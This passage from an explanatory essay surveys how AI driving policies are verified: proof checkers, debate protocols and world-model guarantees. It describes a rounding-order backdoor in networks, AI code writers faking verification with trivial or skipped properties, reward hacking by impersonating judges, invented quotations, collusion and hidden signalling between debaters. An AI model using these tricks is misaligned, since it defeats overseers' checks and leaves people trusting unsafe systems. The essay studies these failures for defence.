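However, many proofs are longer than necessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that aren't needed to derive the final contradiction. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%.

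### How much the checker itself has to be trusted

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is written in C++ and does its arithmetic with rounded numbers, so it could share some of the verifier's faults. Other researchers later rewrote it in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove properties of the checker. They did not try to verify a whole neural network verifier, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes as close to infeasible.

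In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) chose a proof format that works with several verifiers. A proof lists the cases but gives no weights. For the small network, it would contain only the first two columns of the table above. The checker then has to prove for itself that each case is impossible, using the commercial solver Gurobi.

The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. NeuralSAT and the checker together found and checked proofs for 363 of 400 problems within 1,000 seconds per problem, while Marabou and its own checker did so for 70. Part of this difference comes from NeuralSAT being faster than Marabou on these networks. The share of received proofs that the checker confirmed is a fairer measure of its performance, and ranged from 93.7% to 99.4% across four configurations of NeuralSAT and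 α,β-CROWN.

Besides the 800 lines, a user has to trust Gurobi, a large closed-source program that also works with rounded numbers. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. They also tested the checker's core with a tool that explores possible paths through a program, but only to a limited depth. Their method handles larger networks than Marabou's, but its check is less trustworthy. A team could use it during development and then, if the network is small enough, produce a proof with weights for the final policy.

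### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold on a chip that rounds. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding every result to three significant digits has the same effect. If x is 0.504, the denominator is 1.504, which rounds to 1.50, and the result is 0.336. If x is 0.506, the denominator rounds up to 1.51 and the result falls to 0.335.

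In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice gives 2⁵³, because each sum rounds back, but adding the two ones first gives 2⁵³ + 2. In slides from the company Continental (2025), Szász and colleagues describe how to turn such differences into a backdoor. A dishonest designer could add a few units that compute this sum and subtract 2⁵³. The result might be 0 on the verifier's computer and 2 on the vehicle's chip if the two add in different orders, and the 2 could raise the score for "keep speed".

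This defeats the purpose of proof-carrying code, because the recipient has to trust the producer. Newer slides from Continental (2026) describe a verifier that allows for every order in which numbers can be added. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

Another defence is to prove the property with a margin. Suppose a separate analysis shows that rounding can change the difference between the two scores by at most 0.001. If the verifier proves that "brake" always scores at least 0.002 higher than "keep speed", the vehicle will also brake on the real chip. The backdoor would fail this check because rounding can change its output by 2. LeanDojo's library can prove such limits on rounding errors, but LeanDojo's *TorchLean* notes that the proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

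The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the unsafe region, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026, the organisers ran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input had to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly. If the output was clearly unsafe, the counterexample was valid and refuted any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output missed the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received full points, but other tools lost none.

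For the vehicle, a tool might calculate that "keep speed" is ahead of "brake" by 0.00002, while the organisers' run puts it behind by 0.00003. The new rule does not penalise anyone for this difference, but it also does not determine what the vehicle would do. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their environment also rounds numbers.

### AI systems that write code with proofs

A language model can act as the untrusted producer. GasStationManager's *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (2025), a post on a forum for Lean users, presents an app in which a person writes the property and an AI model returns a Lean program with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using neural networks to learn how to do a task, then having AI systems turn what the networks have learned into verified code. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to convert more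 of their knowledge this way. As with Skalse's similar proposal, one doubt is that some skills may have no short program.

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with the solver hints removed, and the AI has to supply the missing hints. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus had the best result, 68%, when the test came out in 2024. By 2026, a system called DafnyPro had reached 86.2%.

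Writing both the program and the proof is harder than writing the proof alone. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, standard language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which has the smallest checker of the three. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean author has to justify, which probably explains much of the difference.

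On another Lean benchmark, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but completed the proof for only 4.9%. That model dates from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how current systems perform.

A verified program may still be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) tested an AI system on programming-contest problems and verified its solutions to 52 of 100 problems of medium difficulty. The researchers then translated the 52 programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, so none failed because of a wrong answer. Python is a slow language, which may account for some of the failures, but the proofs covered only the programs' answers, not their running time. If a vehicle's program must make a decision every second, it needs a proof that its decisions are correct and that it makes them in time.

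Worse, an AI system can satisfy the verifier without proving anything of value. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines this problem in AI-written code. Asked for a verified braking program, a language model could cheat in several ways:

- It could leave out the property, or replace it with one that is always true, such as that the program returns either "brake" or "keep speed".
- It could add a condition that never occurs, such as a gap that is both above and below 20 metres, so that the proof covers no cases.
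- It could mark the difficult part with one of Dafny's instructions to accept a statement as an axiom or skip verification.

AxDafny searches the finished code for missing or trivial properties and for these instructions, and uses a second language model to look for other tricks. A simpler precaution is to keep the property in a separate file that the AI cannot change. *SkillForge* (2026) instead measures two success rates, one for programs that pass the verifier and one for those that also behave like a reference program. That comparison is useful for measuring an AI system, but a new policy may have no reference program.

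### Where faults have turned up in verified software

Verified software has contained faults, but most of the documented ones lay outside the proofs. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. Only CompCert's core, which is verified, produced no wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts without a proof, such as the code that first reads the program, or came from an incomplete description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction.

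In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proven part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

Proof checkers have bugs too. The developers of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, wrote in 2020 that an average of one critical bug had been found in it every year. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement.

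People rarely trigger such bugs by accident, because they are trying to prove things they believe to be true. An AI system under training may be more likely to find them if it earns a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof. Checking the final proof with a second kernel written by different programmers takes little extra work and helps guard against this, since both kernels would need to have the same bug to accept a false proof. Independent kernels already exist for Lean.

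### What remains for people to check

Someone has to decide whether the proven statement is the one they wanted. The newsletter *New open tool* (2026) calls a mismatch between them the "intent gap" and describes a program, claimcheck, that looks for it. A language model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the tool compares the translation with that requirement. This could help the readers in the experiments on temporal logic, who often approved rules that allowed a loss. But a language model may miss the same losing case, so it is still worth testing each property on a faulty policy, as described earlier.

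A proof checker cannot confirm that the vehicle's brakes and sensor perform as the proof assumes, so an engineer has to measure them. Assumptions about software are easier to list, because Lean can print the axioms and a search can find any instruction that skips verification.

Finally, the recipient should run the checker on their own computer and on the exact file that will go into the vehicle. A fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, can later confirm that the vehicle is still running the policy that the proof covers. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the fingerprint will no longer match.

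## Using a second AI to find faults or debate safety

Many policies are too complicated for a person to read and too large for a verifier to analyse, so there is no proof for a proof checker to confirm. For example, a driving policy that works from camera images may have millions of weights, and nobody can write a formula for every scene it might encounter. For such policies, Heitzig suggested in the forum exchange that another AI should try to prove the policy unsafe.

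### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest way to use a second AI is to give it the policy, the environment model and the property, and have it look for a run that breaks the property. Such a run, like a verifier's counterexample, is easy to confirm by replaying it in the model, so nobody has to trust the second AI. If it reports a false fault, the only loss is the time spent replaying the run.

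A failed search is much harder to interpret, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places. Suppose a fault affects one in 40,000 combinations of gap and speed. A searcher that tries 10,000 random combinations has a 22% chance of finding it. A cleverer searcher might try only gaps up to a metre shorter than the braking limit, which make up about one two-hundredth of all combinations. If the fault lies there, 600 tries give a 95% chance of finding it. But this searcher will never find a fault at much shorter gaps.

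Engineers can measure how well a searcher finds faults by planting some in copies of the policy, using the same method and arithmetic as for a human reviewer. They should plant faults of several kinds and sizes and calculate a detection rate for each, because the cleverer searcher above would find every fault of one kind and none of another. If the policy is a neural network, they can plant a fault by training a copy on examples that contain a mistake. They can also use real faults from earlier policies, such as the cart-pole tree's rare failures.

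These tests measure whether an AI can find faults, but not whether it will report them honestly. An AI that could tell planted faults from real ones might report only the planted ones.

Replaying a run also shows whether a reported fault is real only if someone has defined the property being checked. If the searcher reports that the policy overtakes cyclists dangerously, and nobody has defined "dangerously", a person has to judge the claim. The searcher might mislead that person, so having another AI argue the opposite case may help.

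### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for this purpose in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues meant the debate game mainly for training. The AIs would practise against copies of themselves until they were good at it, and afterwards people would need only the opening answer. Someone checking a static policy could instead run a debate about whether the policy is safe.

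The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, two AIs debate where a person should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but if both AIs always raise their strongest objection, this one line of argument is enough to show which answer withstands criticism.

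The mathematical version replaces the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one AI makes a single statement x, the judge can confirm any answer for which some x makes H(q, x) true. These are the problems in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the first AI wins only if it has a statement that survives every reply:

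∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, takes this form with a polynomial number of rounds. Optimal play therefore leads the judge to the right answer.

The theorem assumes both AIs play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and leave open whether people are good enough judges.

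As noted in Skalse's comparison of proofs and chess moves, a checker can reach PSPACE by questioning a single solver. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why a second AI is still useful. The results for a single solver require an exact mathematical definition of the problem, so they fail if the checker has to consult something that can't be defined this way, such as human judgement. Competition between two AIs can make up for the missing definition.

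The 2018 experiment was a toy version of debate that used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only six pixels in total. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random and 88.9% when the programs chose them. Its accuracy in the debate fell to 74.4% if the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit at the start.

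### Halving a run of 1,024 steps

The same paper describes a debate about a long simulation, and this kind of debate can be applied to the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle starts 10,235 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second, and its policy is the original faulty tree, which at this speed brakes only when the gap is below 15 metres. One AI, the defender, claims that after 1,024 one-second steps the vehicle has stopped safely 5 metres from the obstacle, and the other, the challenger, denies it.

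The defender must state the gap and speed at the midpoint of the run. The challenger then picks the half it says contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Halving | Disputed steps | Midpoint | Defender's gap and speed at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | 5,115 m, 10 m/s |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | 2,555 m, 10 m/s |
| 3 | 768 to 1,024 | 896 | 1,275 m, 10 m/s |
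| 4 | 896 to 1,024 | 960 | 635 m, 10 m/s |
| 5 | 960 to 1,024 | 992 | 315 m, 10 m/s |
| 6 | 992 to 1,024 | 1,008 | 155 m, 10 m/s |
| 7 | 1,008 to 1,024 | 1,016 | 75 m, 10 m/s |
| 8 | 1,016 to 1,024 | 1,020 | 35 m, 10 m/s |
| 9 | 1,020 to 1,024 | 1,022 | 15 m, 10 m/s |
| 10 | 1,022 to 1,024 | 1,023 | 7.5 m, 5 m/s |

The last entry is false. The challenger disputes the step from 1,022 to 1,023, and the judge enters a gap of 15 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second into the tree. The tree returns "keep speed", so the next gap is 5 metres, and the defender loses. The defender would also have lost with a true entry for step 1,023, because a vehicle 5 metres away at 10 metres per second crashes in the final step.

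If the policy is the repaired tree, which brakes at 20 metres, the defender's claim is true. The defender can then give the correct state at every midpoint, and whichever step the challenger ends up disputing will pass the judge's check.

The procedure needs three things:

- Both sides and the judge must agree on the starting state.
- They must agree on the environment model. If the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the judge will approve a false claim about the road.
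- The judge needs a trusted way to run one step, including the exact policy file and the same rounding as the vehicle's chip.

If passing through an unsafe state matters, the claim must also cover the whole run. Engineers can make it do so by adding an entry to the state that records whether the vehicle has ever been in an unsafe state.

Any computer can replay 1,024 steps, so debate saves little work here. It would save far more on a run of a trillion steps, which takes only 40 halvings, or when a person has to judge each step. The debaters still have to work out the state at each midpoint.

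Usually the question is whether the policy is safe from every permitted starting state. The challenger can then begin by naming a starting state, and the debate continues as before. If a starting state that leads to a crash exists but the challenger can't find it, the defender still wins, so the debate is only as reliable as the challenger's search.

### Arguments too large to search

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a related problem, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. In debates where people played both the debaters and the judge, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that had to contain an error somewhere but was so large that neither side could find it.

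Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are hard to find. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself with a test that doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the claims this way, and can also say that the honest proof must contain an error that is hard to locate.

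Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. The physics questions used in their debates were more worrying, because Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying and saw no way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

An argument about a policy could have the same structure. Suppose the defender divides the possible starting states into 1,024 groups and claims that each group is safe. The challenger strongly suspects that one group contains a fault, perhaps because similar policies have had one, but doesn't know which group. If it disputes one group, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the faulty one. An honest defender of a safe policy could give the same argument, so the judge would almost always see the same debate in both cases.

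The debate about a single run avoids this problem because either side can calculate the state at any midpoint and see where the other's account goes wrong.

### What the newer theorems assume

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) extends this advantage to any computation that the honest side can carry out, and the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's to S log T, while the number of questions that need human judgement stays constant. In the example, the judge reads log₂ 1,024 = 10 midpoints, each consisting of a gap and a speed.

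The theorem assumes that the AIs can write out their reasoning as steps that a person could check, and can predict how people would judge those steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be unable to write out such steps, because even when its own computation is short, a version that people can follow may be too long for it to produce.

Random events need a different procedure. If the brakes sometimes fail, a dishonest defender could describe a run in which they always happen to work. Each step would look plausible even if the whole run was very unlikely. To prevent this, the procedure in a second theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), requires the defender to give the probability of each outcome. Both debaters contribute to the random number that selects the outcome, so neither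 can control it. If the challenger disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by sampling that step many times.

This theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the probabilities at each step by a small amount ε changes the probability of the final result by at most Kε. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of brake failure led to a crash probability of about 2%, so K is about 2. If a failure in any of 1,000 seconds would cause a crash, K is about 1,000. The number of samples the judge needs grows with K², and with the theorem's constants it is more than 30 million even for K = 2. The constants may be much larger than necessary, but a judge who has to ask people for each sample could not collect anywhere near that many.

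In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded to the obfuscated-arguments problem with prover-estimator debate. According to Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, it works as follows:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim.
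4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted judge decides whether it is true.

If one in 1,024 groups of starting states is unsafe, the estimator can give each group a 99.9% probability of being safe without having to locate the unsafe one. A dishonest prover cannot gain from estimates that are right on average.

The guarantee requires the estimator to respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy, and the claim must have a proof that breaks down into simple enough parts. The breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. The claim about 1,024 groups does not seem to meet this last condition. If the groups are independent and each group's probability of being safe falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that all are safe falls to about 36%. A claim that a policy is safe everywhere often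 has this form, so the theorem may not apply where a checker most needs it.

Guan and Hou tried to train language models to play this game on questions about long reading passages, but the training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou don't think the result refutes the theory. It is also weak evidence about how the game would work in practice, because models can't really play it if they can't break a claim into relevant parts.

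### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

In most debate experiments, a judge chooses between answers to a question. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped a judge when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. In another study that year, Kenton and colleagues mostly gave the judge the same information as the debaters and found little or no benefit. Part of the benefit in the first study therefore probably came from the judge learning what the hidden text said. Engineers can give a judge the whole policy file, so the second study is closer to checking a policy.

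Later studies with human judges have been fairly encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and each person judged one debate.

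| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Several people, with weighted votes | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. Individual judges started below 50%, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these mistakes, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is far too unreliable to approve a vehicle.

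*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation of the mixed results for AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a team can easily test both conditions before relying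 on a judge.

Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these experiments. A single independent criticism provided most of the benefit, which suggests that a team with limited time should start with an AI that is good at finding faults before organising a full debate.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments mentions none in which AIs debated whether a policy was safe. The programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used come closest, because a program, like a static policy, is a fixed object, and the critic can name an input on which it fails. But a contest program's output is either right or wrong, with no environment model to dispute and no need to decide what counts as harm.

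### Training AIs to be checked

The debaters in most of these experiments had no special training for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with rewards based on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, Flash Lite. In one set-up, the model only wrote solutions. In the other, it also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

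Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, then held steady. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain, because engineers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

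The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing very long criticisms, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A debater trained this way may make many false accusations, and a judge who can't replay them may reject a good policy.

Prover-verifier games train an AI to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, who alternately trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions and a larger prover to write them. Sometimes the prover had to write a convincing wrong solution, from which the verifier learned what to look out for. Engineers could use the same approach to make policies easier to check, but a policy that is easy to follow can still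 be unsafe, as in the example with thresholds of 15 and 50 metres.

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four parts: training has made the AI good at debate, an AI that is good at debate is mostly honest, the AI will stay honest in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

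Experiments so far only partly support the second part. The third part relies on continuing to train the AI while the company uses it, which a static policy rules out. The fourth part would be hard to claim for a vehicle, because a single error can kill someone.

### Judge error and collusion

A judge's mistakes are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary test because a debater can deliberately exploit them. A judge that is right about 99.9% of steps will rarely err on one chosen at random, but a dishonest defender who knows which steps the judge misunderstands can place the false claim in one of them.

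Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which technique worked. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. However, training an AI to win debates would also select for techniques that change verdicts.

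Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. The weighted votes of human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

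Cross-examination is another remedy, meant for debaters who change their story. Barnes and Christiano save a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the defender says that the vehicle "brakes in good time", the challenger can ask the copy for the exact gap. A dishonest defender must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself.

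Debate also fails if the two AIs work together. Irving and colleagues made the game competitive partly because two AIs both rewarded for seeming honest could agree on the same lie. They also worried that a very capable AI might tamper with the software so that both sides won. Holland and colleagues show that, even without collusion, a debater can win with accurate statements chosen to also convey other information to the judge.

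The competition affects the AIs only during training. If engineers later use the trained models to debate a policy, neither is rewarded for exposing a fault. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same fault, especially if that model wrote the policy. Using models from different developers reduces both risks, although models trained on similar data may still miss the same faults.

The best way to test a debate is to run it in full on a mix of sound policies and policies with planted faults, and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. This measures the challenger, the defender and the judge together.

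## Deciding on deployment when the proof covers only a model

The safety proof for the repaired tree applies only if the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared. Suppose rain reduces that to 3. At 20 metres per second, the tree brakes only within 60 metres of the obstacle, so at 61 metres the vehicle keeps its speed for another second, which leaves 41 metres. It then needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

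The mistake is in the environment model, which the proof assumes is correct. Every step of the proof is valid, so a proof checker would accept it regardless of the actual conditions.

Engineers can allow for rain by giving the verifier a range of decelerations instead of a single value. If the brakes always deliver at least 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle must brake whenever

d ≤ v + v²/6,

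and the invariant becomes d > v²/6. Keeping the speed preserves the invariant for the same reason as before. If the vehicle brakes for a second at some deceleration a, and does not stop within that second, the gap shrinks by v − a/2. The worst-case stopping distance v²/6 shrinks by (a/3)(v − a/2), which is at least as much because a is at least 3. If the vehicle does stop within the second, it travels v²/(2a) metres, which is at most v²/6. The deceleration can even change from one second to the next.

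The wider range makes the vehicle more cautious on dry roads too. At 20 metres per second, it now has to brake 87 metres from the obstacle instead of 60. Ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared of deceleration would raise this to 220 metres. Someone has to decide where the range ends, based on which roads the vehicle will use.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general framework for this kind of guarantee, with three parts. A world model, which corresponds to the environment model here, describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The result may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that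 converges with more computation. As in Skalse's earlier proposal, nobody has to understand or trust whatever produced the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the vehicle.

| Level | World model | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Engineers train a policy on recorded drives and trust the result |
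| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the next gap and speed |
| 2 | A learned model that people test against models they already have | The learned model gives high probability to the textbook braking formula |
| 3 | A model that human experts have fully audited | Engineers approve the formulas for the next gap and speed |
| 4 | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics | A proof derives the range of decelerations from the physics of tyres and water |
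| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The policy returns "brake" whenever the rule requires it |

The example at level 5 is a single-decision check, which holds on any road but does not rule out a crash. No policy could satisfy "never hits the obstacle" at level 5, because in some possible worlds the brakes fail. A stronger kind of guarantee may therefore have to be about a weaker property.

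One design can combine a strict model of the system's sensors with a looser model of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the policy to be safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict what any one person will do, but the set has to leave out some behaviours, such as deliberate collisions.

They also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, the chance of a new error is at most ε. Then a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one decision per second and an ε of one in 10,000, the guarantee for an hour's drive falls to about 70%. The real risk may be much smaller, since many model errors are harmless, but the proof cannot establish that.

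### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that such guarantees will not protect against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Proofs concern systems of symbols, Dickson reasons, and the models that connect them to the physical world are rough. The worst threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely, and even with a good model, people would lack the measurements needed to set its starting conditions. The paper notes that the most advanced cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and that a multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

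Dickson's best practical example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the verification did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

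A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it criticises a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain known pathogens would not require a model of the human body, as proving that it can never produce anything harmful would. This is a good reply for dangers that people can list in advance, but it does not help with a new pathogen, just as the braking rule does not help when a lorry is close behind.

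Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker in proportion.
- An AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

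The first reply is sound, but if the uncertainty is large, the guarantee may be too weak to justify deployment. The second is less convincing, because an AI might rely on a model that people cannot read or check, and a policy can cause harm by accident without an accurate model of the world. The third is correct and gives engineers a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that the assumptions will be accurate enough.

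Part of the disagreement is about what to call the result. Dickson accepts that engineers can use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but objects to calling the estimate a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A model may therefore prevent many accidents even if it cannot guarantee anything. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a similar middle position, favouring a mixture of methods but complaining that many papers on formal verification claim too much.

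In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's employer at the time, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools of this kind. The verifier has probably advanced the most of the three parts, because AI systems are now much better at writing formal proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with modelling. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues still listed the environment as an open problem. Most methods they surveyed assume that how the world responds is known or can be approximated accurately, but real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. Researchers have also not settled whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set of them.

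### What clean test runs add

Testing the real vehicle can reveal errors in the environment model, because the true deceleration affects the result even if nobody has measured it. The number of clean runs limits what engineers can conclude.

If the vehicle crashes with probability p on each independent approach, the chance of n approaches without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n when p is small. This gives the earlier figure of 3,000 clean runs for a failure rate below one in a thousand. A target of one in a billion would need three billion clean runs, which would take a single vehicle about 5,700 years at a minute each. Ten thousand simulators could finish in seven months, but they would test the policy only against another model of the road.

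Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a vehicle drives a million miles without needing help, one can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. "Probably" is justified, but the evidence is weak, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing the test without needing help. The 95% upper confidence bound is three failures per million miles.

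If one of the runs ends in a crash, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs around 4,700 runs in total to support a bound of one in a thousand. Engineers usually fix the fault instead, and then have to restart the count because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

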